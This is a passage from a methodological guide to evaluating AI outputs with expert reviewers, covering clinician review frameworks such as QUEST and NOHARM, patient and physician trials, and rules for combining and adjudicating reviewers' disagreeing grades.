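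Even approved code may need fixing later. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared 6,774 merged pull requests from agents with 5,044 from people in the same projects. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. For 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes, the agent that wrote the change also wrote the fix, so some of the repair work may have taken people little time. If a project merges the accepted changes, the evaluator can check six months later how many have needed fixing.

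## Running a clinician review of medical answers

Clinicians can't test medical advice by running it, as maintainers can with code, so a review has to include an explicit question about what would happen if someone followed the advice. Tam and colleagues drew on their review of earlier studies to design QUEST, a three-phase procedure for evaluating medical answers. In the first phase, planning, the team decides what the model is for, who will use it and what would count as success, and then chooses the cases, reviewers and questions. In the second phase, reviewers grade the answers and resolve their disagreements. In the third, the team takes the mean or median grade for each quality and compares the results with automated scores.

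The name comes from five principles, which cover 17 dimensions of an answer.

| Principle | Dimensions | Example of a question for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | Accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement with established facts, usefulness | Does the answer reflect current best practice? |
| Understanding and reasoning | Understanding, reasoning | Did the model understand the question? |
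| Expression style and persona | Clarity, empathy | Is the answer easy to follow? |
| Safety and harm | Bias, harm, self-awareness, fabrication or plagiarism | Could the information harm someone? |
| Trust and confidence | Trust, satisfaction | Would the user rely on the answer? |

Tam and colleagues advise choosing only the evaluation dimensions that suit the task. Leaving out accuracy, comprehensiveness or harm is hard to justify if anyone may act on an answer. Trust and satisfaction are for the model's intended users to rate.

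### Choose realistic cases

Real questions often leave out important facts and include irrelevant ones, unlike exam cases. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took the cases for their safety benchmark, NOHARM, from 4,356 written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice about a patient. Three physicians read a random sample and picked 149 cases that were detailed enough and clinically important. They changed details such as ages and laboratory values so that nobody could identify the patients. A case stayed in the benchmark only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and its recommendations. The final set has ten cases from each of ten specialties.

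Doctors rarely ask specialists about simple problems, so error rates on the questions they do ask don't apply to everyday questions. An evaluator testing a chatbot for the public would do better to sample questions that patients have actually typed, including vague ones.

Testing the same case in several forms is also worthwhile. For each NOHARM case, specialists chose ten changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the altered cases.

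For models that support clinical decisions or answer patients' questions, Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 cases. This number is the 75th percentile of sample sizes in the studies they reviewed, so it reflects common practice rather than a calculation of how many cases a review needs. If 1% of a model's answers could cause severe harm, a random sample of 130 answers has a 27% chance of containing none of them (0.99¹³⁰). The evaluator would need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

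### State who is asking and what is known

ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which hosts NOHARM, includes a sample answer about a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. The answer recommends urgently referring the patient to an allergy specialist and withholding the next dose until the specialist has cleared it. A doctor can act on that advice, but a patient at home would first need to know which symptoms require an ambulance.

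Each case should state whether the person asking is a patient, a relative or a clinician, which country they are in, and what they know. The model and the reviewers should get the same information. Reviewers who know the final diagnosis may mark an answer down for missing something nobody could have known when the question was asked.

Adding missing facts to a case makes it easier to grade but also easier to answer. In 61% of the NOHARM cases, specialists made small changes to the recommendations or added missing details. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the added information may have improved the results of both models and physicians. If real users are likely to leave out an important fact, some cases should omit it too, and reviewers should give credit for asking about it.

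### Collect the answers and hide their source

The evaluator should record the model's version, the date and the exact prompt, because each can affect the results. In NOHARM, a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations helped general-purpose models but made clinical search tools worse. These tools look up medical articles or guidelines before they answer, and they probably had suitable instructions already. Wu and colleagues also typed some cases into clinical products by hand. Wherever both results were available, the products scored lower this way than through their programming interfaces, though the tests were run on different dates. An evaluation of an app for patients should use answers collected from the app itself.

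Reviewers should not know which model or person wrote an answer. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 41 reported blinding their reviewers, 20 did not blind them, and 80 did not report whether they had. To blind a review, the evaluator can put all the answers in the same format, remove phrases that identify a chatbot, mix in answers by clinicians and shuffle the order.

QUEST calls for six reviewers for clinical uses, although one of its worked examples asks for seven. Few evaluations have close to that many, and the median among the studies of clinical decision support was two.

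### Grade correctness, harm and omissions separately

The invented reply about sudden blurred vision combines true statements with dangerous advice. One overall grade would hide that, whereas a form with separate fields records both the accuracy of the statements and the danger of the advice.

| Field | What the reviewer enters | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Each statement that is wrong or out of date | None |
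| Errors of commission | Each action the patient should not take, and how severe the harm could be | Waiting a few weeks to see an optician: severe |
| Errors of omission | Each necessary action that is missing, and how severe the harm could be | Getting care the same day: severe. Asking about pain, flashes or weakness: moderate |
| Likelihood of harm | Low, medium or high, if the patient does only what the answer recommends | Medium |
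| Ability to judge | Yes, or the reason for abstaining | Yes |
| Comment | What a better answer would have advised | Go to an emergency eye clinic today |

The severity and likelihood of harm need separate fields because a rare death and a common rash may otherwise get the same middling grade. Reviewers also need to know whether to assume that the patient will follow the answer exactly. Without that instruction, one reviewer may call an answer harmless because most people would see a doctor anyway, while another calls it dangerous.

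Omissions are easy to overlook because there is nothing on the page to mark. QUEST lists omission as a related concept under accuracy and completeness under comprehensiveness, so reviewers using a form copied from it could record a missing warning in either place. To catch omissions, reviewers can write down what a good answer must include before they read the model's. Tam and colleagues describe a similar method for emergency triage. Experts decide how urgent each case is without seeing the model's output, and other clinicians then compare the output with those decisions.

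### Adjudicate by a rule set in advance

Careful clinicians sometimes disagree about harm, and an evaluator who sees the disagreements before choosing a rule for resolving them could pick one that favours a particular model. In QUEST, reviewers discuss their differences, revise the instructions and grade again until they reach, for example, a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. This is safest on practice cases, because reviewers who repeat the real grading until everyone agrees may only learn to conform. In one of QUEST's worked examples, reviewers start with ten outputs and discuss them before grading the rest. Kappa can also stay low when harm is rare, however careful the reviewers are.

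A senior colleague can also settle disagreements between reviewers. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had two doctors check each clinical note, and a clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided the cases where they disagreed. This is quick, but the disputed results then depend on one person's standards.

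NOHARM settles disagreements between physicians by a fixed rule, without discussion. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise it drops one level. This prevents one anxious reviewer from inflating the harm rate, but it also downgrades some errors that are truly severe. If each physician independently recognises a severe error 80% of the time, all three will recognise it only 51% of the time.

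### How NOHARM gets from possible actions to a score

In most clinical reviews, clinicians read every answer. For NOHARM, physicians rated possible actions beforehand, and an LLM judge now checks which of those actions an answer recommends. The judge can therefore use the same ratings to grade models built after the physicians finished.

Wu and colleagues first asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations in each case. After merging duplicates among the 17,278 suggestions, they had 4,249 possible actions, including tests, drugs with doses, advice to the patient and follow-up. Collecting bad suggestions as well as good ones helps because people writing a rubric can't foresee every mistake. But the score still only counts recommendations that match an action on the list, so it misses any other mistakes.

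A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, then gave 12,747 ratings, three for each action. They used a scale from 1 to 9 and considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost. Actions rated 7 or higher are appropriate and belong in the answer, while those rated 3 or lower are inappropriate and do not. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean that the benefit is uncertain. Leaving out an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 could cause severe harm. The same mistakes could cause moderate harm for actions rated 8 or 2, and mild harm for those rated 7 or 3. The three ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions.

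Severe, moderate and mild errors have weights of 24, 8 and 1. Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with a simple urinary tract infection. The actions below follow their example, but the ratings are invented.

| Possible action | Three ratings | Belongs in the answer? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a recommended antibiotic | 9, 9, 9 | Yes | 24 |
| Tell the patient to come back if fever or back pain develops | 9, 9, 8 | Yes | 8 |
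| Order a urine test | 7, 7, 7 | Yes | 1 |
| Order a CT scan | 3, 3, 3 | No | 1 |
| Send the patient to the emergency department | 3, 3, 3 | No | 1 |
| Prescribe an opioid for the pain | 2, 2, 2 | No | 8 |

The warning about fever has a weight of 8 because one physician rated it 8, so the rating of "severe" was not unanimous.

Suppose an answer recommends the antibiotic, the urine test and the CT scan. Its precision is the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate, and its recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that it includes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

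precision = (24 + 1) / (24 + 1 + 1) = 0.96

recall = (24 + 1) / (24 + 8 + 1) = 0.76

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.85

A second answer recommends the urine test and the warning but omits the antibiotic. Everything in it is appropriate, so its precision is 1, but its recall is 9/33, or 0.27, and its F1 score is 0.43. It also counts as a case with potential for severe harm.

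A single rating can change an answer's score substantially. If the third physician had given a 9 to the warning missing from the first answer, the omission would have been a severe error, and the score would have fallen from 0.85 to 0.67.

### How often answers could cause severe harm

Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent language models and four clinical search tools. The share of cases in which an answer could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. More than 80% of the severe errors were errors of omission. The clinical search tools had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences among them.

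For comparison, the researchers calculated the result for an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. This "Do Nothing" baseline had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Someone who recommends nothing can't make an error of commission, so these are the cases with at least one action that all three physicians considered critical. Every model did better, though the worst model's rate was still two-thirds of the baseline's.

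The baseline is useful if patients would otherwise get no advice for weeks, but it is too lenient if they could see a doctor, who would also have recommended most of the critical actions.

The high share of omissions partly reflects strict grading. Wu and colleagues found that the LLM judge often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the missing items were advice to the patient or follow-up plans, which the clinician may have expected to handle without being told. The severe-harm rates therefore describe what could happen if a clinician treated the answer as complete, not how many patients would be harmed in ordinary use.

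The judge seems to match answers to actions reliably. On 1,410 decisions that three physicians had also made, it agreed with them slightly better (kappa of 0.80) than they agreed with each other (0.78). This check covers only the matching, and a correct match still produces the wrong grade if the specialists rated the action wrongly. Most of the specialists worked at academic medical centres, and their habits may differ from those of doctors elsewhere.

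### Check a summary sentence by sentence

A summary is easier to check than advice because reviewers can compare it with its source. Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, which produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences in total. They recruited 50 doctors to check the notes.

The doctors checked each sentence of the note against the transcript and marked unsupported ones as hallucinations. They then went through the transcript and marked each clinically relevant sentence missing from the note as an omission. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

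| | Total | Share of sentences checked | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 1.47% of note sentences | 84 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 286 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% compared with 17%). But omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of all major errors, close to the share in NOHARM. A review that only checked whether the note's sentences were true would have missed most of the major errors.

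The method can also show whether a change to the system helps. A revised prompt cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from four to one across 25 notes. Having the model first extract a list of facts from the transcript raised major hallucinations from four with the earlier prompt to 25, although that step sounds as if it should improve accuracy. These comparisons are more useful than the final error rates because the team refined its prompts on the kind of mock consultations it was grading. All the researchers also worked for Tortus AI, which was developing the system.

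This method doesn't transfer directly to advice, because the transcript contains everything a note should include, but a patient's question doesn't contain the answer. NOHARM's list of rated actions partly replaces the transcript, since reviewers can use it to see what to look for. Without such a list, reviewers can catch false statements by going sentence by sentence, but someone still has to work out what is missing.

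### Test doctors with the model

Even a perfect grade for an answer doesn't show what its reader will do, so Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The researchers varied the order and scored the plans the same way as the models' answers.

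Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, whether it was GPT-5.4 or a tool of their choice, but they still scored below the leading models on their own. Some physicians with access never used it. Scores differed more between physicians who used AI and those who did not than between the assigned groups, but the comparison by use is weaker evidence because physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in other ways.

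In the chats, GPT-5.4 made many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's advice in those chats. Grading the model's answers alone could not have revealed these omissions. A later section covers how AI advice can mislead doctors who rely on it.

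The trial still measured written plans rather than care. A doctor may give a patient routine advice without writing it in the plan, which would count as an omission in this trial.

### Test patients with the model

Members of the public miss even more of what a model could tell them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems to imagine having at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

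Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a condition.

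The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, well below their rate with the full scenario. Some information never reached them. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and only seven of those users added more later. Users also left about half of the relevant suggestions out of their final answers. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and the users' final lists were hardly better at 38.7%, so users had little success telling good suggestions from bad ones.

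Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A reviewer who saw only the first conversation would have approved it.

Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients as a cheaper alternative to human participants. Language models playing the patients got better results than people did, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. Scores on exam questions about the same conditions predicted the human participants' results no better.

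The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. But the study's design is still practical for evaluators. It tests the model alone, people with the model, and similar people without it.

### Test the product under pressure

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and presented each under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians had independently decided how urgent each case was. According to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent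 enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases.

According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), ChatGPT recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but underestimated others, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. When the case description played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high. For example, a 10% chance of such advice would rise to about 57%. An evaluator who graded only one version of each case could not have discovered this effect.

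Reviewers should grade the recommended action separately from the reasoning, because the explanation can be better than the advice. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health sometimes recognised warning signs and still recommended delayed care.

This study tested the product's answers to written cases, so it doesn't show how many patients would have stayed at home. The results apply only to the version OpenAI was running at the time, and other products can behave differently. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool for physicians tended towards caution. Caution also has a drawback, since needless emergency visits take up staff time that sicker patients need.

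### Follow the model into a clinic

Only a study in working clinics can show whether a model changes the care patients receive. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), which Wu and colleagues cite, reports one such study, covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an assistant built on GPT-4o that checked their decisions during visits and alerted them to possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a sample of visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

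These figures reflect things that a review of the assistant's text would miss, such as whether clinicians noticed the alerts and had time to act on them. But the physicians who counted the errors were again judging written records, and patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they had recovered. Penda Health also ran the study with OpenAI, which makes the model.

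Rare harms are hard to measure even in a study of this size. If an assistant reduced serious harm from 1% of visits to 0.8%, a trial would need about 35,000 visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Most evaluators can't run a trial that large, so they have to rely on clinicians' predictions about rare harms.

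## Resolving disagreement between experts

Qualified reviewers often disagree about the same output, as METR's maintainers and the German physicians did. An evaluator who collects several verdicts on each output needs a rule for combining them, and the right rule depends partly on why the reviewers disagree.

### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of HealthBench's 34 general criteria. At least two physicians judged each of the 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them. Physicians said "met" in 77% of judgements, so two physicians who said "met" at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of pairs. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36.

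Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much of the variation in the verdicts came from each source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| The case and everything else | 81.8% |

The low figure for physicians means few of them were consistently strict or lenient. Excluding the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Replacing a few harsh graders would therefore have reduced disagreement very little.

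Roughly 60 of the 81.8 percentage points are disagreement between physicians about the same answer. The rest are real differences between answers, since the figure also includes cases where two physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it. The estimate uses the variance between two people judging the same case, which for yes-or-no verdicts is half their disagreement rate. Here that variance is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18.

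Some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician in the dataset graded the same case twice, so nobody can measure this. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Missing information had a clearer effect. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately labelled what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained.

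| Conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording made the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Physicians can perhaps agree that an answer should admit uncertainty when the evidence is unclear, but when the patient's age is missing, each of them has to guess it. As a psychiatrist in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) said, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

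Filling in the missing facts is therefore a sensible first step, but its benefit is unproven because nobody added the facts and had the physicians grade again. The three labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Vague questions may also call for different criteria, which may be harder to judge.

Physicians did not disagree less when they graded within their own specialty, but this test was weak. The dataset does not give specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred them from the conversations each physician had graded, which a language model had sorted by field. On average, a physician's most common field made up only about 42% of their cases, so specialists may well agree more within their field without this test detecting it.

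Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases would divide physicians, using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. The predictions were only slightly better than chance (AUROC of 0.58). An evaluator can't save money by sending only the contentious answers to a second reviewer, because there is no good way to identify them beforehand.

### Rules for combining grades

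| Rule | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Use the verdict that most reviewers gave | Overrules a reviewer who alone noticed a real error |
| Most severe grade | Flag the output if any reviewer flags it | Produces many false alarms |
| Discussion | Reviewers grade alone, then talk until they agree | Takes time, and a confident reviewer may sway the others |
| Senior adjudicator | A more experienced person decides the disputed cases | Depends on one person's standards |
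| Full spread | Publish every grade without combining them | Gives no single verdict to act on |

A majority requires at least three reviewers. In HealthBench, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two, so most of its disagreements are ties.

Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each wrongly flags 15% of good answers and misses 40% of bad ones. Under the most-severe rule, a good answer escapes only if all three leave it alone, and the group misses a bad answer only if all three miss it:

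good answers wrongly flagged = 1 − 0.85³ = 39%

bad answers missed = 0.4³ = 6%

Under the majority rule, at least two reviewers have to make the same mistake:

good answers wrongly flagged = 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 6%

bad answers missed = 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%

The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 1,000 answers, of which 100 are bad.

| Rule | Good answers wrongly flagged | Bad answers missed | Answers flagged | Flags that are right |
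|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 15% | 40% | 195 | 31% |
| Most severe grade | 39% | 6% | 441 | 21% |
| Majority | 6% | 35% | 119 | 54% |
| All three must flag | 0.3% | 78% | 25 | 88% |

The most-severe rule suits safety screening because a missed bad answer could hurt a patient, while a false alarm only requires a second look. Nearly four in five flags are wrong, so someone has to check each one. NOHARM counts an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. That rule works like the one in the last row, so it is a poor choice for screening.

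The majority rule is better than the most-severe rule for comparing models. Suppose one model gives bad answers 10% of the time and another 20%. The majority rule would flag 12% and 18% of their answers, and the most-severe rule would flag 44% and 50%. The gap is about six points under both rules, but false alarms under the most-severe rule add so much random variation that it would need more than twice as many answers to establish the difference with the same confidence.

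OpenAI has used both rules for code. It filtered SWE-bench Verified by the most severe label. For SWE-Bench Pro, it estimated how many tasks were broken by escalating disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review and reporting the five engineers' most common label. Under the most-severe rule, five reviewers like those in the example would have labeled 56% of the sound tasks broken.

### When all the reviewers miss the same error

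The calculation optimistically assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose 30% of the bad answers contain an error that none of the three reviewers would recognise, and each reviewer misses one in seven of the remaining bad answers. Each reviewer still misses 40% of the bad answers overall, but the most-severe rule now misses 30% instead of 6%.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) reports many errors that whole groups of annotators had missed. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, section by section. The annotators were unanimous on 1,339 sections, and agreed on an error in only six of them. GPT-5 then pointed out possible errors in hundreds of sections that no annotator had marked. Adjudicators reviewed these along with the sections that had divided the annotators, and confirmed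 most of the suspected errors. A single annotator had caught only about 20% of the errors, judged against the adjudicators' verdicts.

An evaluator who sends only disputed outputs for adjudication will miss errors that all the experts share. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend also reviewing a random sample of the outputs that all the experts agreed on.

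### Discussion and senior adjudicators

Some of the clearest evidence on discussion between experts comes from medical imaging. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists look for diabetic eye disease in 1,958 photographs. Working alone, the specialists each found 74% to 82% of the moderate or worse cases. Taking the majority of their grades raised this to 88%, and they identified the remaining 12% only through discussion. The comparison is biased in favour of discussion, because the correct grade was defined as the consensus the same three specialists reached by discussing the cases.

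Still, the discussions uncovered specific mistakes. Some apparent signs of disease were dust spots on the camera lens, and the specialists had been using different cutoffs between grades. They agreed on more precise definitions, which resolved many of the disagreements.

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared the same methods on 1,100 chest X-rays. Taking a majority improved agreement for all six findings studied, such as fractures and fluid in the lungs. Discussion improved it further for only some of them. It therefore makes sense to try a majority first and keep discussion for the findings where it helps.

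A senior adjudicator reads only the answers that the first two reviewers disagree about, which in the example is about 278 of the 1,000 that a third reviewer would read. If the adjudicator is as accurate as the first two reviewers and decides independently, the result is the same as a majority vote of three. Even a perfect adjudicator would not catch the 16% of bad answers that both reviewers missed (0.4²).

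In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had two oncologists answer each of 500 questions about the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The oncologists agreed on 65.2% of the questions. A senior haematologist settled another 28.6%, and the researchers excluded the remaining 6.2%. In 39.2% of the disputes the haematologist settled, the two answers were equivalent. The difference was clinically insignificant in another 36.4% and clinically significant in 8.4%.

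Excluding questions can change a model's score. The AI system in this study matched the experts on 79.6% of the 469 questions that remained after 31 were excluded. Its score on all 500 could be from 75% to 81%, depending on how it did on those 31.

The experts' agreed answers also contained mistakes. In one run, 115 of the system's answers differed at least partly from them. The senior haematologist decided that the system was right in 11 of these cases and that both answers were defensible in 39, so 43% of the differences were not model errors.

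Adjudicators disagree with one another too. When Cecil and Freedman gave some sections to two medical experts, the experts agreed on 81%, but they were nearly always agreeing that an error was present, and alpha was only 0.05. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67%. Some experts who had seen no error changed their minds after reading the annotators' or GPT-5's comments. They may have learned something, or a persuasive comment may have misled them. Cecil and Freedman had adjudicators record a verdict before reading anyone's reasons, which at least shows how often the comments changed a verdict.

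### Averages look more reliable than single grades

In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) had five senior practitioners score diagnoses and prescriptions by 16 models and 60 physicians. The practitioners scored each of nine aspects of every report from 1 to 5. Xie and colleagues call the scoring "highly reliable", with intraclass correlation coefficients from 0.748 to 0.940.

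Those figures describe the average of five scores. Averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks, so an average is more reliable than any of the scores in it. For an average of k raters, this formula gives the reliability of one:

ICC for one rater = ICC for the average / (k − (k − 1) × ICC for the average)

The lowest value, 0.748, was for the instructions on how to take the medicine. For one rater, it becomes 0.748 / (5 − 4 × 0.748), or about 0.37. This lowers the usual label from the border between "good" and "excellent" to "poor". The highest value, 0.940, falls to 0.76 for one rater.

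| Raters averaged | ICC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.86 |

The averaged figure is the right one for the scores that Xie and colleagues published, because those scores are averages. But someone who uses their scoring form with only one practitioner should expect 0.37. Jafari and colleagues report both values for their three psychiatrists, 0.525 for the average and 0.269 for a single psychiatrist.

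Mixing outputs of very different quality can also raise the ICC. For the instructions on taking the medicine, the ICC was 0.645 among the models' reports and 0.643 among the physicians', but 0.748 when Xie and colleagues combined them, probably because the combined reports differed more in quality. For one practitioner scoring only physicians' reports, the ICC would be about 0.26.

### Error to correct or information to report

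Averaging can also hide disagreement about what a good answer is. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented messages about mental health after a 90-minute group practice session. They disagreed more about answers on suicide, self-harm and hallucinations than about those on attention disorders.

The experts' ratings differed most on whether an answer made the limits of the AI's role clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5. Of the 170 answers that a colleague gave a 4, this psychiatrist gave 163 a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their scores would give those 163 answers a 3, a rating that neither of them thought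 was right.

Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication would force one psychiatrist to give up a defensible view. They propose that experts state their approach before they start, and that evaluators report ratings separately for each approach. Their study had only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common each view is. Some of this disagreement looks avoidable. The evaluator could ask separately whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help, and reviewers would probably agree on both. Whoever is responsible for the product would then decide whether to require the reminder.

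Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend deciding before grading starts what a disagreement on each criterion would mean. In their example, two reviewers grade a note written after a doctor's visit. If they disagree about whether the note includes the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, one of them is wrong and an adjudicator should correct the grade. Whether the note is complete enough is a matter of judgement, so the evaluator should keep both grades.

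The same distinction applies to code, where running the program can settle many factual disputes. The table lists common causes of disagreement in both fields.

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer overlooked something | One clinician didn't notice a missing warning | Adjudicate and correct the grade |
| The reviewers disagree about what code does | Does the function crash on empty text? | Run it |
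| The question lacks a fact | The patient's age is missing | Add the fact, or give credit for asking about it |
| The criterion has two possible meanings | "Makes its limits clear" | Split or rewrite it, then grade again |
| The reviewers have different standards | Are extra input checks welcome? | Ask whoever will maintain the code, or report every grade |
| A reviewer is inconsistent | The same person changes a grade a week later | Have reviewers regrade a sample, and average more of them |

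Programmers disagree often enough for these distinctions to matter, as the agreement figures in the section on costs show. Whatever the cause of a disagreement, the evaluator should keep the original grades, because nobody can reconstruct them from a majority or an average. A split is also a useful warning. If one psychiatrist in three considers an answer about suicide harmful, someone should review that answer again before patients see others like it.

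### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

When experts disagree about a grade, no model or LLM judge can match all of them. Pairs of HealthBench physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, and in each of those a judge can match only one of the two. Even the best possible judge would therefore match the physicians' individual verdicts only about 89% of the time (100 − 22.5/2), so a judge that matches 85% is only about 4 points below the maximum.

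Unstable labels also make scores uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2021 calculation by Chen, Mermel and Liu, in which a model's measured agreement can range from 40% to 100% when labels are only 70% reproducible. Suppose a model matches 70% of the labels, and a second round of labelling changes 30% of them. The model's score falls to 40% if all the changes affect labels it had matched, and rises to 100% if they all affect labels it had missed.

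Cecil and Freedman found an even larger difference when they measured what share of GPT-5's error flags were right. The share was 2% when judged against the sections where all the annotators agreed, which would make GPT-5 useless as an error detector, but 90% when judged against the medical adjudicators' verdicts. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the adjudicators had reviewed GPT-5's own flags and read its comments, and new runs that they had not reviewed scored lower. But most of the difference came from errors that the annotators had missed.

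The choice of expert can matter as much as the rule for resolving disagreement. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists judged which of an AI tool's warnings were meaningful. The urologists' agreement was only slight to fair, so the tool's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement the researchers used.

The majority view of a group of experts varies less than one expert's view, so it is easier to match. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) reports that an automated judge matched the majority of three physicians on 96.2% of items, with a kappa of 0.91, while pairs of physicians reached kappas of only 0.54 to 0.61. This difference doesn't show that the judge was better than a physician, because the judge was compared with a majority and the physicians with each other. In the worked example, two reviewers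 agree on 74.5% of the good answers, but a fourth reviewer of the same ability would agree with the majority of the other three on 81%.

Abou Mrad and colleagues advise reporting results separately for cases where the clinicians agreed and cases where they disagreed, and checking whether other defensible labels would change the conclusions. An evaluator comparing two models can check this by scoring both models against each reviewer's grades separately. If the reviewers' grades favor different models, the evaluation has not established which one is better.

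## How expert reviewers are misled, and how to prevent it

When reviewers disagree, the evaluator knows that something needs checking. But a well-written wrong answer, or an AI analysis that they all read before grading, can mislead all of them into agreeing on the wrong grade.

### Wrong answers that look right

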